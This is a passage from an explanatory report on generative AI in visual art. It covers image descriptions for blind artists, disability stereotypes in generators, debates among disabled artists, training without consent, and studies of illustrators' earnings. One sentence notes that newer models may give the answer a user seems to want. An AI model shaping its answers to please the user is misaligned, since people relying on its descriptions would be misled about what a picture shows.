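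*How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) provides better figures on accuracy. For two weeks in late 2024, 20 blind and low-vision people used an app based on GPT-4o to describe photographs from their daily lives. The app's first descriptions were limited to one sentence, and 91.8% of them contained no invented details, but 22.2% of its answers to follow-up questions were incorrect. These errors matter to artists because directing a picture requires follow-up questions, such as where the light falls or whether a hand looks right.

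One participant, P20, photographed his own clay sculptures and asked the app to describe the parts one by one, to learn how a sighted person might interpret them. He knew the sculptures by touch, so he could recognise a badly wrong answer. Blind people interviewed for *More Than Just Access* (2026) likewise found errors easiest to catch when they already knew the subject. With a generated picture, an artist has much less knowledge to check a description against, because they know what they asked for in the prompt but not what the generator added.

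Blind users often miss errors in image descriptions. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) cites earlier research in which blind users identified only about half of the mistakes made by object-detection software. Some people compare two apps, but in *Misfitting With AI* (2024), the apps sometimes disagreed, which left the question unresolved.

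How an artist words a question can affect the answer. In the GenAssist study, one participant asked where the lollipop was in a picture that had none, and BLIP-2 replied that it was in the man's mouth. Newer models can also give the answer a user seems to want, so it is probably safer to ask what expression a woman has than whether she looks stressed.

Some commercial tools now describe the pictures they produce. Adobe Firefly does this for each picture it generates or edits, according to Adobe Research's *Adobe Firefly’s alt text* (2026). Previously, the description repeated the prompt, so it could mention things that were missing from the picture. In Adobe's example, the new text mentions damp moss, a pinecone and a fallen cedar branch around a mushroom. Adobe Research gives no accuracy figures, and no published study seems to have tested how well current models describe generated art to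 blind artists.

*VizXpress*, an experimental image editor for blind people, uses GPT-4o to comment on a picture's framing, lighting and overall feeling, and to suggest changes. This could help someone who wants a warmer portrait but doesn't know which setting to adjust. However, an artist who cannot see the picture may find it hard to tell which comments are factual and which are matters of taste.

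More accurate descriptions would solve only part of the problem. In *Beyond Being Accurate* (Kim, Oskiper and colleagues, 2026), ten blind and low-vision people heard descriptions of 3D models, rebuilt the models in clay and then asked for one change. Researchers played an AI assistant and answered from prepared scripts, which avoided the invented details that real AI systems add. The participants formed a general impression of the objects but did not know enough to specify changes, partly because they could not ask about features they were unaware of.

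Only two of the ten had used 3D modelling tools before, and a solid object is harder to describe than many pictures. But someone directing an illustration would face the same difficulty. An artist can ask for a hand to be fixed only after learning that something is wrong with it, and an accurate description such as "a man at a desk" may not mention the flaw.

### Asking a sighted person

A sighted helper can notice a badly drawn hand without being asked, and one who knows what the picture is for can say whether it works. A helper in the room can also guide the artist's finger over a raised print while explaining it. But an artist who relies on one helper's opinion may end up with pictures that suit that helper's taste.

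Getting help from a describer also takes time. The two experienced describers whom Huh and colleagues recruited took about 21 minutes to describe each set of four pictures. They listed an average of 2.25 differences between the pictures, compared with 4.55 for GenAssist, but reported more of the drawing errors. At that rate, ten rounds of prompts would take about three and a half hours of a describer's time, though a friend answering a few questions would be much quicker.

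Some artists would rather not ask other people to describe images. P7, who took part in both GenAssist studies, asked only a handful of people because he feared others would think he was not independent. He valued generating pictures partly because it gave him more privacy. He might prefer an imperfect description available at any hour to a better one that required a favour.

Artists can combine AI descriptions with help from sighted people. Some participants in *Misfitting With AI* checked occasional AI answers with sighted people to learn which kinds they could trust. A blind illustrator could use AI descriptions to discard pictures that clearly miss the brief, then ask a sighted person to look at the last one or two before a client sees them. This would take far less of the helper's time than describing every attempt, but the artist could still reject a good picture because of a wrong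 description, as P10 did.

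## Who gains access, and whether access justifies the tools

Access to art can mean being able to make a picture at all, to make the picture one had in mind, or to be accepted and shown as an artist. A blind illustrator, for example, may make, check and correct a picture and still find that no gallery will show it. Image generators clearly help many people make pictures. It is much less clear that they help people make what they intended, and there is little sign so far that they help anyone gain acceptance.

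### What different groups gain

The entries in this table are inferences from how generators work and from small studies, not survey results.

| Group | Making a picture at all | Making the intended picture | Being accepted and shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained amateurs | Large gain | Some gain, less when details matter | Little gain |
| Disabled people | Large gain for those who cannot draw | Depends on whether they can sketch, see the result and enter corrections | Little gain, and perhaps new suspicion |
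| People with little money | Large gain, if they already have a device and a connection | Limited by the cost of repeated attempts | Little gain |
| People who do not write English | Large gain, if the software handles their language | Limited by translation and by Western defaults | Little gain |

Amateurs gain speed and polish, though not necessarily more creative pictures, as the ratings that Rondini and colleagues collected suggest.

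For people with little money, the price depends on how they buy. At OpenAI's developer rate of about 2.5 cents a picture, 100 rounds of four pictures would cost:

100 × 4 × $0.025 = $10

This leaves out the smaller charges for prompts and reference images. One artist interviewed by Hayward and colleagues found $30 a month excessive, but at this rate it would buy about 1,200 pictures. Paying by the picture, however, requires a developer account and some way of sending requests, which is another barrier. Equipment and infrastructure matter too. *Understanding the Video Content Creation Journey of Creators with Sensory Impairment* (Xiao, Bandukda and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 video creators in Kenya who had visual or hearing impairments. Poor infrastructure and inaccessible tools held them back, and they relied on trusted people as well as on AI.

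Someone who does not write English can ask a chatbot to translate a prompt, but may be unable to judge whether the translation is right. Earlier research has found that image models stereotype or underrepresent non-Western communities, so the generator may also fill in whatever the prompt leaves open with Western faces and settings.

Whether AI-assisted art is accepted depends on other people. *The Work of Art in the Age of Infinite Production* (Heer, 2026) describes the artist Paul Freeman's ten-week residency at Calgary's Central Library. Freeman, who in the 1990s made wall-sized works by enlarging collages on a photocopier, had chatbots write a custom program that expands an image piece by piece. He had never opened a command-line window before, so AI gave him access to programming. But he competed for the residency with decades of earlier work behind him, and his selection still caused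 a dispute. *Everyone in this AI art row has a point* (May, 2026) reports that a Belfast gallery's decision to show AI-generated art also divided creative workers.

Some critics say that people who only prompt are not artists. Heydon (2026), in *The AI Artist Paradox*, argues that if the generator is just a tool, its maker is the artist and the person typing is a consumer. Disabled artists also face obstacles unrelated to software. Li and Fritsch (2026), in *Disability Arts as Disability Justice*, found that racialised disabled artists in Canada struggle to get recognition, spaces and resources.

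### Nine people make videos about disability

A study of disability advocates shows that people can make a picture without making the one they intended. In 2024, their organisation produced ten short videos about disability history. In each, a member told the story to the camera, and a technical staff member filmed and edited it. In *Creating Disability Story Videos with Generative AI*, Niu, Clements and Kim (2026) asked nine members to make a one-minute video with AI instead.

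Each participant thought of a story about disability. ChatGPT turned it into a six-scene script, DALL·E 2 illustrated the scenes, and another program read the narration aloud. The participants dictated or typed their prompts and asked for changes, but a researcher operated all the software over a video call. The researcher therefore did much of what the staff member used to do, and the study does not show whether the participants could have made the videos alone.

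All nine participants finished a video in a session of about 90 minutes. One video showed a man with a walker who couldn't enter a restaurant because of its stairs, and another showed a wheelchair user who couldn't board a Boston tram because the ramp was too steep. Seven participants told their experiences through invented characters. This may be the study's best evidence of a new kind of access, because they could speak publicly about disability without showing their faces. One man also liked that he could show a crisis without anyone having to film it.

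The software had trouble depicting disability. The man who wrote about the restaurant asked for a posterior walker, which the user pulls behind them, and got an ordinary one. A man with cerebral palsy wrote about a student who needs help taking notes, and the software put the student in a wheelchair. It also showed the student writing while asking someone else to write for him. A visually impaired man objected to his character's dark sunglasses, and had to remake several images because they showed a braille display that was not plugged into the computer.

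Some people need more time than others to correct mistakes like these. "The walker should be behind him, not in front" has 45 characters, which would take four and a half minutes to enter at ten characters a minute, the slow rate used earlier for switch users. An artist whose characters match the generator's defaults never has to enter that correction.

Seven participants were positive about sharing AI videos with the public. Of the other two, one thought the quality was too low, and the visually impaired man saw no point unless a major television network showed the video. He also complained, "You're asking the computer to do the thinking for you." Niu and colleagues recorded what people said they would do, not whether they posted anything or anyone watched. The participants were all under 35 and came from one organisation. DALL·E 2 was already old, so a current generator would probably keep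 a character's shirt the same colour between scenes, but it is less certain that it would draw the right walker.

### How generators picture disability

The wheelchair that nobody asked for fits a wider pattern. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models*, generated 800 pictures with Stable Diffusion XL and DALL·E 3 in July 2025. One prompt asked for a person with a disability. The others asked for a person with a mobility impairment, a blind person and a deaf person. The researchers then used CLIP similarity scores to see which specific group the general pictures most resembled:

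lean towards a group = similarity to that group − average similarity to the other two

In an invented example, if the similarities were 0.80 for mobility impairment, 0.70 for blindness and 0.66 for deafness, the lean towards mobility impairment would be 0.80 minus the average of the other two, or 0.80 − 0.68 = 0.12. In both models the general pictures were closest to mobility impairment, and the lean was larger in Stable Diffusion XL. CLIP also responds to colour and background, so the scores can be used to compare the groups but not to count how many wheelchairs appeared.

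OpenAI had taken more steps than the makers of Stable Diffusion to reduce such defaults, but those steps did not fix all of them. When the researchers compared pictures of mental disorders, software rated those from Stable Diffusion XL as more negative, while human judges thought DALL·E 3's were worse. DALL·E 3 drew richer scenes, which could contain more emotion but also more clichés.

Part of the cause is the training data. In *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation*, Thieme, Marques and colleagues (2026) explain that disabled people are scarce in pictures collected from the web, and that automatic quality filters often discard pictures of marginalised groups. The software that scores generators can make this worse by giving low scores to accurate pictures of assistive technology and high scores to wrong ones, such as a braille display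 drawn as a sheet of paper.

Teaching users to notice stereotypes helps a little. Mack, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Interface Support for Evaluating Disability Bias in AI-Generated Images*, asked 103 people, 35 of them disabled, to imagine choosing pictures for a presentation about disability. Each person rated ten generated pictures, eight of which contained a stereotype such as a pitiful expression, a superhero pose or a hospital setting. The researchers then randomly assigned each person a one-page guide to stereotypes, AI comments on each picture, both, or neither, and asked everyone to rate the same pictures again.

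| Help given | Likelihood of using a stereotyped picture, before (1 to 7) | After |
|---|---|---|
| Guide | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Guide and AI comments | 4.2 | 3.6 |

People who saw the guide had about 85% higher odds of giving a lower rating than those who did not. The AI comments had no significant effect, and some people followed the comments even when they were wrong. The guide also made people less confident in their own judgement, perhaps because they had learned how much they could get wrong.

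Recognising a stereotype put off only some participants. Two lowered their rating of an image of a blind person in a blindfold from 7 to 1, but others wanted the person in the picture to "look" disabled and would accept a cliché to get that. In a follow-up study, ten people used a working generator, and some who spotted a stereotype could not find a prompt that removed it. A disabled artist would usually know better what was wrong, but would still depend on the generator to correct it.

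### Disabled artists who defend the tools

*The Myth of Pain and the Ableist Policing of Art* (2026), by an artist who writes as FACELESS, makes the strongest case for access. It attacks the belief that art must come from suffering or physical labour. FACELESS argues that severe nerve pain does not inspire anyone, because it leaves room only for the wish that it would stop. A tool that lets a person work around the pain is therefore, in this account, "an analgesic" and not a cheat.

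FACELESS compares today's artists with Stephen Hawking, whose predictive software nobody called cheating. His disability was visible, and Cambridge University and Intel supported him. People with multiple sclerosis, neuropathic pain or severe fatigue may look healthy and have no engineers to build tools for them, so commercial AI is their closest equivalent to his equipment.

The argument about money and visibility is good, but the history is partly wrong. Hawking was still using a hand switch when he finished *A Brief History of Time* (1988). FACELESS says the transformer powered his software, but that design dates from 2017, a year before his death. Hawking also chose his words one by one from the software's suggestions. An image generator adds much that its user did not choose, so his example supports a tool like PromptAssist better than it supports a one-line prompt.

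The essay mainly criticizes the demand for proof, such as recordings of the work in progress or files with every layer intact. FACELESS calls this "functionally identical" to demanding medical records at the gallery door. Artists either reveal a private illness to justify their tools or stay silent and let people call them frauds.

This is a real dilemma, but it doesn't necessarily mean that every question about method is an insult. Contest organisers who ask entrants to tick a box for AI learn which tool someone used, but not why. The problem arises when ticking the box brings hostility that only a medical explanation would calm. Even artists who dislike AI resent having to prove they didn't use it. In *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*, Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2026) interviewed a fan artist whose friends record themselves drawing so that nobody accuses them of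 using a generator. Taylor and colleagues warn that compulsory verification would take away an artist's right not to disclose.

Other disabled people have reasons both to use AI and to oppose it. Way, an actor and writer, types by clicking letters on a screen and dictates when tired. In *The Accommodation Was Always Possible* (2026), he says he needs AI to work. He also belongs to two unions that went on strike in 2023, partly to stop AI replacing their members, and he lost jobs and healthcare because of the strikes. The tools he lists mostly turn his own words into text, unlike the software the unions feared. Because both are called "AI", it is easy to defend one by pointing to the other.

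Use of a tool is also poor evidence of approval. Johnson, Lewis and colleagues (2026) held focus groups with 20 disabled people, and their paper's title, *I Don’t Trust it, but I Use it*, sums up an attitude that usage figures would miss. An American survey cited by Taylor and colleagues found that disabled people viewed AI more negatively than non-disabled people did.

### Disabled artists who reject the argument

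In Channel Kindness' *Art Has Always Been Accessible* (2026), a disabled artist disputes the claim that AI is the only accessible way to make art. The artist points out that Frida Kahlo painted lying down, with a mirror above the bed and a special easel, and that Matisse began working with scissors. The artist also writes stand-up routines in bed, performs them sitting down, and has made a short film with a crew that included other disabled people. The artist argues that disabled people become inventive because they constantly have to work around barriers, which is nearly the opposite of what FACELESS says about pain.

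These examples disprove the word "only", but they do not show that everyone can adapt, because people who found no workable method did not become famous for their art. Adaptation can also be expensive. Matisse had assistants, and a person who can move only one thumb and cannot pay an assistant has fewer choices than he did.

A second complaint is that non-disabled people use disabled people's lives to defend a product. Art Crime Archive's *Accessibility or Exploitation?* reports that many disabled artists, including the critic and essayist Daniella Ryan, objected to a tweet saying that generative AI "brings down barriers" for disabled people. Semper Floreat, an Australian student magazine, quotes a commenter who finds the argument patronising when organisations exist for people who paint with their mouths or feet. *Disability, Technoethics, and Power* makes the related political objection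 that companies market AI as a benefit to disabled people, but the public has hardly any say in how they design or introduce it.

The complaint is fair when a company or a stranger makes the argument on disabled people's behalf, but it applies much less to FACELESS or Way, who are describing their own lives.

Critics also propose alternatives. The Channel Kindness writer asks for "accessibility, education, awareness, and acceptance". grunt gallery, a Canadian art gallery, offers a template letter called *Appendix* for people to send to officials. The letter accepts that AI can help, but says disabled people often use it because human support is missing or too expensive. It asks for rules to stop AI from replacing interpreters, captioners and support workers.

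The price difference shows why this worries people. At an assumed $30 an hour, a sighted helper's three and a half hours describing ten rounds of pictures would cost:

3.5 × $30 = $105

A month's subscription at $30 costs less than a third of that. An arts funder with a tight budget could easily decide that a disabled artist who has the software no longer needs the helper, although the helper notices mistakes that the software misses. Grantmakers in the Arts' *Disability Culture Lab on AI, Policy, and Creative Power*, a podcast episode for funders, puts disabled artists' autonomy at the centre of such decisions. A grant that the artist could spend on either the helper or the software would fit that aim.

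### A similar dispute among writers

Novelists had much the same argument in 2024. That September, National Novel Writing Month (NaNoWriMo), an American charity that challenged people to write 50,000 words every November, said that condemning AI outright had "classist and ableist undertones", as 404 Media reported. In a revised text, reproduced by File 770 (2024), the charity gave three reasons. Some writers cannot afford to hire people for feedback, some need help because of how their brains work or because they are writing in an unfamiliar language, and some have less chance of a publishing contract.

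Several members of NaNoWriMo's writers' board resigned. The writer of a post quoted by Literary Hub said that many of the objectors were disabled, and suspected NaNoWriMo of using the language of disability to protect a partnership with an AI company. ProWritingAid, one of that year's sponsors, sold AI features. NaNoWriMo amended the statement several times and finally declared "a position of neutrality", according to Publishers Weekly (2025).

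The charity closed in 2025. Jane Friedman, who writes about publishing, notes that it had run a deficit in four of the previous six years. It would therefore be wrong to blame the closure on its statement.

NaNoWriMo's reasons had some merit, but the first concerned feedback on a writer's own draft, and NaNoWriMo used it to defend a category of tools that includes software that writes the draft. It is easy to make the same mistake with visual art, because "AI for accessibility" covers both a program that describes a blind artist's sculpture and one that generates a sculpture for the artist.

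### Training without consent

Many artists would object to image generators even if every disabled person found them useful, because developers trained them on artists' work without asking. Taylor and colleagues give the fullest recent account of this view. Their participants called the training "stealing", "theft" and "an invasion of privacy". One, who makes textiles, ceramics and prints, no longer puts work online and shows it only in person. This artist doubts that companies would respect an option to withdraw.

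Another participant compared training with a rule among fan artists. Tracing someone's drawing without permission is taboo, but many artists publish basic figures for others to draw over, and using those is fine because the maker agreed. A third participant thought consent would make generators "a lot more ethical" but still worried that people would use them to produce insulting pictures.

The interviews took place between March and May 2024, although the paper is from 2026. The researchers recruited 15 participants through Reddit and Twitter. All lived in the United States, and those who gave their age were between 20 and 33. Nine disliked generative AI, four were neutral and two liked it. Only one made a living mainly from art, and four were disabled. The interviews show why some artists refuse generative AI, but cannot show how common refusal is among artists, queer artists or disabled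 people.

Supporters can reply that people need access now. A painter whose hands fail this year cannot wait for lawsuits to end or for someone to train a generator on licensed pictures, and refusing to use existing generators would not remove anyone's work from their training data.

The painter's need is a good reason to use the only tool available, but it does not explain why the tool's developer, with far more money and time, could not have asked artists for permission or paid them. Some disabled artists are also among the people whose work may have been taken.

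Several participants in Taylor and colleagues' study found private use more acceptable than use for profit. A rule based on that preference would accept a disabled hobbyist's use of the tools, but it would be hardest on disabled illustrators who must sell their pictures to make a living and may need the help most.

Building a collection with consent is possible on a small scale. Thieme and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, paid three organisations to define good depictions of their members. The organisations represent people with dwarfism in the United States and Kenya and blind people in Kenya, and each agreed to assemble 400 pictures, or 1,200 in total. The HunyuanImage 3.0 team started with more than 10 billion. The smaller collection could help correct or test an existing generator, but it could not replace the pictures the generator was trained on.

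### Questions of fact and of value

Better evidence could settle some of these disagreements but not others.

| Disagreement | Kind | What could help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether adapted methods let disabled artists make what they intend | Mostly factual | Comparing the same artists' work with and without a generator, with good equipment both times |
| Whether AI leads funders to cut human support | Factual | Budgets and hours of support before and after |
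| Whether a generator trained only with consent would serve disabled artists as well | Factual | A blind comparison on their own projects |
| Whether disabled people's needs can justify training on work without consent | Value | Argument, bargaining or law |
| Whether artists owe the public an account of their methods | Mostly value | Evidence on deception and harassment would inform it |

The answers to the factual questions will differ from person to person. Adapted methods may work very well for a leatherworker with a strain injury and very badly for someone who can move only one muscle, so an average across disabled artists would mislead both.

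How hard the question of consent is also depends partly on how well a generator trained with permission works. If it worked as well as one trained without permission, nobody would have to choose between a disabled painter's access and another artist's consent, and developers would have no excuse for ignoring either. If it worked much worse, people who agreed on all the evidence could still disagree about whose claim should come first, and some of them would be disabled artists with a claim on both sides.

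## What happens to artists' work and pay

A disabled illustrator who starts using a generator and a painter whose work was used to train it may compete for the same commission. The generator lowers the cost of a picture by cutting the time it takes to make. Artists' earnings then depend on how many more pictures people buy at the lower price, how many newcomers start selling them, and who keeps the savings.

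### Hours, prices and the number of artists

Take an invented illustrator who charges $400 for a picture that takes 10 hours, or $40 an hour. A generator halves the time to 5 hours, but the price falls by 60%, to $160:

$160 / 5 hours = $32 an hour

Hourly income has fallen by 20%, even though the illustrator works twice as fast. In general:

new hourly income / old hourly income = (1 − fall in price) / (1 − fall in hours)

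With these numbers, that is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Hourly income would stay the same if the price fell by 50%, to $200. If the price fell by only 30%, the illustrator would make $56 an hour.

The illustrator also needs enough orders. Earning $400 at the new price takes two and a half pictures and 12.5 hours of work, assuming that clients want that many. For artists as a group:

average income = price × pictures sold / number of artists

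If the price of a picture falls by 60%, buyers have to order 2.5 times as many pictures for total spending to stay the same. Even then, if the number of artists grows by a quarter, the average artist earns 20% less.

Instead of paying less per job, a client can use the time saved to ask for more versions and revisions, as the Chinese illustrator P2 found.

### A leaked generator and a Chinese commission site

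Some of the best evidence on how demand responds comes from October 2022, when hackers leaked the image generator of NovelAI, a company whose software drew only in an anime style. Copies spread quickly in China, where most people had no access to foreign generators. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) uses the leak to study Mihuashi, a site where customers commission artists, based on 197,068 orders from January 2022 to February 2023.

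They compared orders for full-length anime characters with orders for wallpaper, which they expected the leak to affect much less. Most of the studies in this section use the same method, called difference-in-differences:

estimated effect = change in affected jobs − change in comparison jobs

It works only if the two kinds of job would otherwise have followed similar trends.

| | All orders | Completed orders |
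|---|---|---|
| Average price | 47% lower | 39% lower |
| Number of orders | 235% higher | 223% higher |
| Total value | 76% higher | 97% higher |

The paper reports a 64% fall in price, a 121% rise in orders and a 56% rise in revenue, but these are estimates on a logarithmic scale written as percentages. An estimate of −0.643 means the price was multiplied by e^−0.643, or about 0.53, a fall of 47%. The table uses converted figures throughout.

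Growth in demand therefore more than offset the lower prices, and artists who had joined the site before the leak won 97% of the completed orders after it. This is encouraging for artists, but it does not show that their hourly income rose, because nobody measured their hours. If the generator had halved the time per picture, a 47% fall in price would have left hourly income about 5% higher.

Most of the growth came from personal orders, for artwork that customers may not use commercially. Many small, cheap orders lower the average price even if existing clients pay the same as before, and the price of commercial orders fell by only about 9%. The prices are also the lower end of the budget range that customers posted, not actual payments.

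The study compares one kind of picture with one other, so anything else that made anime characters popular that winter would look like an effect of the leak. It also covers less than five months after the leak. Generators of that period were bad at small corrections, and Zhang and colleagues suggest this is why customers still needed an artist. Current generators accept corrections in plain words, so the same customers might now manage without an artist.

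### Newcomers and the artists they crowd out

On a site that sells finished pictures, newcomers had a much larger effect. Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, describes a large marketplace for stock images, the ready-made pictures that publishers and advertisers buy. In December 2022 it announced that artists could sell generated images if they labelled them, though it kept some of its markets closed to AI. Comparing open and closed markets gives these estimates:

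| | All images | Images made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Active artists | 47% more | 29% fewer |
| Images produced | 136% more | 15% fewer |
| Sales | 82% higher | 28% lower |

Dividing sales by the number of artists suggests that the average artist on the site sold about 24% more than before (1.82 / 1.47). Among those who worked without AI, total sales and the number of artists fell by almost the same proportion (0.72 / 0.71), so the average remaining artist sold about as much as before. That average excludes artists who stopped selling work made without AI. Some probably gave up, while others may have switched to AI.

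Image quality, as measured by software, rose by 10% overall and by 2% among pictures made without AI. Goldberg infers that the weaker artists left. Those who stayed tended to move into niches with fewer generated pictures.

Illustrators who post their work for free face a similar problem with attention. In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) studied Pixiv, a site for anime and manga art, before and after the launch of a prominent image generator. Illustrators who did not take up AI as their main tool posted less afterwards, and illustrations received fewer bookmarks. Posts fell more among illustrators who drew characters that were also popular subjects for AI pictures, such as Pokémon. Illustrators who find clients through Pixiv have reason to worry about getting fewer bookmarks, even though bookmarks are not income. Comic artists were less affected, probably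 because a comic needs a consistent style from one picture to the next. Newer generators are better at keeping characters consistent, so comic artists may not stay protected.

### Freelance platforms

Sites such as Upwork and Fiverr, where clients hire freelancers for short jobs, tend to show the effects of new technology early. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) attributes this to high turnover and light regulation. A client can stop hiring a freelance logo designer from one week to the next, which is usually easier than dismissing a studio's staff.

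Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024) analysed more than a million job postings on one large platform between July 2021 and July 2023. The published version of their paper, *Who Is AI Replacing?*, reports 17% fewer postings for image creation after image generators arrived, relative to data entry, audio and video work. Postings fell there too, so the 17% is an additional decline. The fall was about 18% for graphic design and 16% for 3D modelling.

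ChatGPT was also released during the period, but the decline had already reached about 13% by then. Other statistical methods gave an overall fall of 10% to 16%, and one showed hardly any fall in 3D modelling. Postings also don't always lead to jobs, and by one count in the study, only about a quarter led to a hire.

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, studied freelancers' earnings on Upwork between January 2022 and April 2023. After DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out, freelancers in design, image and art services got 2.1% fewer jobs a month, and earned 5.2% less, than freelancers in less affected occupations. The average freelancer in the data made around $200 a month on the platform, so the loss is about $10 a month.

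The declines were small, but they were still growing six to eight months after the launches, according to Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, an article by the same researchers. They also found that experienced, higher-priced freelancers lost more than others, possibly because AI helped beginners produce work that clients considered good enough.

Not every early study agrees. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026) cites research on Upwork by Jing Liu and colleagues, who found less disruption in image work than in other fields. Generators have also improved greatly since 2023, so readers can learn little about commissions today even from the studies that agree.

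More recent data are not specific to artists. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers and 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. In the fields most exposed to AI, contracts fell by about 7% relative to unexposed fields, and by 9.6% in the last year of data. Credentials and reputation became less predictive of who got hired, while price became slightly more predictive. If illustration follows this pattern, a good portfolio will protect an artist less from cheaper competitors.

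Siddiq and Zhang measured how exposed different kinds of work are to language models, and translation scored highest. Photography scored only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, although image generators now make convincing photographs. The study therefore shows that the decline on Upwork has continued, but it doesn't show how much of that decline affected illustrators.

Companies' spending records show a similar pattern. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) tracked spending by thousands of firms that use expense software from Ramp, his employer. The share that went to freelance marketplaces fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the share that went to AI companies rose from zero to 2.85%, according to Slashdot's *New Study Tracks How Businesses Quietly Replaced Freelancers With AI Tools*. These figures cover all kinds of freelance work, and they start a year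 before ChatGPT's release, so AI may not explain the whole decline.

### National earnings data

National statistics look much less alarming. In *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, Makridis (2025; published in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* in 2026) used employers' payroll reports and a large household survey to compare American artists in occupations more and less exposed to generative AI from 2017 to 2024. Makridis found little sign that exposed artists' earnings had fallen, and some estimates were slightly positive. By some measures, however, employment in the more exposed occupations grew more slowly in 2023.

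Working hours changed more clearly than earnings. In the household survey, artists in exposed occupations worked longer hours from 2022 to 2024, while their earnings rose modestly in 2023 and then lost some of that gain. An artist who works longer for about the same money earns less per hour. *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI*, Makridis's own summary, suggests that artists may be spending the extra time on more versions and more coordination. ChatGPT only appeared at the end of November 2022, so it can't have caused much of the 2022 increase.

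The study is a weak test of what image generators do to illustrators, because its scores again measure exposure to language models. Composers score about 0.70, animators and special effects artists 0.54, art directors about 0.50 and dancers 0.04, according to Makridis's *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*. The study also compares artists with other artists, so it would not detect a 10% pay cut that affected all of them. Its results do make a sudden collapse in the most exposed occupations unlikely, at least up to 2024.

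### Why the figures disagree

The platform studies and the national data can both be right, because they count different things.

| Evidence | What it counts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Job postings | Requests for work | Direct commissions, and whether anyone got hired |
| Freelancers' platform records | Jobs and pay on one site | Other income, and people who closed their accounts |
| Payroll reports | Employees' jobs and wages | Freelancers |
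| Household surveys | Earnings from all work | People who no longer call themselves artists |
| Surveys of artists | What respondents say happened | Artists who did not respond |

For an illustrator who earns $40,000 a year, $4,000 of it through Upwork, a 5.2% loss of Upwork income would be $208, or about half of one percent of the total. A loss that small would be very hard to detect in a national survey.

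Average pay can rise when lower-paid artists leave the field. If four illustrators earn $50,000 each and a fifth earns $20,000, the average is $44,000. If the fifth leaves to teach, the average rises to $50,000, although nobody got a raise. Departures may also help explain why Demirci and colleagues found a much larger fall in postings than Hui and colleagues found in jobs per freelancer, since fewer freelancers would share the remaining work. But the studies also used different platforms and comparison groups, which could also explain the difference.

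### What professional artists report

Researchers can ask artists how AI has affected their income, but artists may not know why a client stopped hiring them. For their 2026 survey of 378 professionals, Jiang and colleagues recruited 35 people through convention flyers and artists they trusted. They recruited the other 343 through social media and required evidence of professional work, such as a portfolio. Art was the main source of income for three quarters of those who answered that question.

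| Reported effect of generative AI | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Fewer opportunities to earn | 90% |
| Less job security or a less stable clientele | 75% |
| Disruption to employment or business | 61% |
| Less power to negotiate | 57% |
| Lower income | 54% |
| Shorter deadlines | 33% |

The first and fifth rows show that far more artists saw opportunities disappear than had lost income so far, and 43% reported no effect on income. Some may have kept their old clients while finding fewer new ones. A designer and illustrator who was living on a single, very specialised contract attributed this to luck.

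These percentages, like the survey's figures on AI use, are probably too high for the profession as a whole, but the individual accounts show how losses happen. One respondent, whose work included art direction and concept art, had been fired. Another's boss said employees had to "embrace Ai" if they wanted a future at the company, even though every department trying it had found that it did some things worse. One illustrator and animator avoided the subject with managers to keep the peace.

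Artists who refuse to use AI may have to do extra work because of it. One respondent records most pieces being made in case of a false accusation of using AI, and another described the anxiety of having to prove "you are a real person now". Some commission communities settle suspicions with live-drawing challenges, the subject of *But Can You Draw It Live?* (2026). Clients don't pay for this time, so it lowers artists' hourly income. A live test would be unfair to an illustrator who can draw well for only twenty minutes a day.

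### Demand for handmade work

The same suspicion can help artists whose clients want work made by a person. One illustrator and printmaker told Jiang and colleagues that the spread of AI pictures had "just brought me more customers". Other artists said most conventions ban AI from the areas where artists sell their work, and one had built a clientele partly by not using it. Some large clients also set limits. An art director quoted in Adobe's *The Future of Creative Work* (2026), which includes the April survey described earlier, is allowed to use AI for storyboards but not to generate people for a finished advertisement.

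A few success stories cannot show that demand for handmade pictures is growing overall. On Goldberg's stock-image site, sales of pictures made without AI fell by 28% even though every generated picture was labelled. Stock sales may understate demand for handmade work, because buyers often need only a usable picture of a meeting or a sunset. Someone who commissions a pet portrait, or buys a print from the person who made it, is paying partly for the connection with the artist. Such buyers could support some artists, but probably not all those who used to make advertising layouts and stock pictures.

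### Thirty freelancers in Bangladesh

Freelancers in poorer countries do many of the simple jobs that generators do best. For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers between May and August 2025, 11 of them in design and media. Twenty-one said they used generative AI in their work, 16 said it was replacing freelance work, and 13 said both.

Eleven of those 16 thought the losses fell on other people, such as beginners, or on other kinds of work. Hasan calls their situation an "adoption bind". Each freelancer adopts AI to keep up, but when competitors and clients have the same tools, the work looks easier and everyone's prices drop.

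Sajjad Hossain, who had left graphic design for academic writing, described an unwritten rule among freelancers never to design a logo for less than $5. The rule collapsed, and people now charge $1, $2 or $3. A fall from $5 to $2 is 60%, the same as in the invented example, so a designer would have to finish in 40% of the old time to keep their hourly income. Hossain blamed inexperienced newcomers first, then AI and template sites such as Canva. Other designers told Hasan that AI could make a logo in minutes, but that doesn't include the time spent finding the client, agreeing on the design and making changes.

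Clients can get lower prices by saying they could use AI, without having to use it or prove that they could. When Israt Jahan, who does marketing and offers designs to clients, asked them why they wanted to pay less, they answered, "I can do this with AI, too." An artist who doesn't know whether a client is bluffing may accept the lower price.

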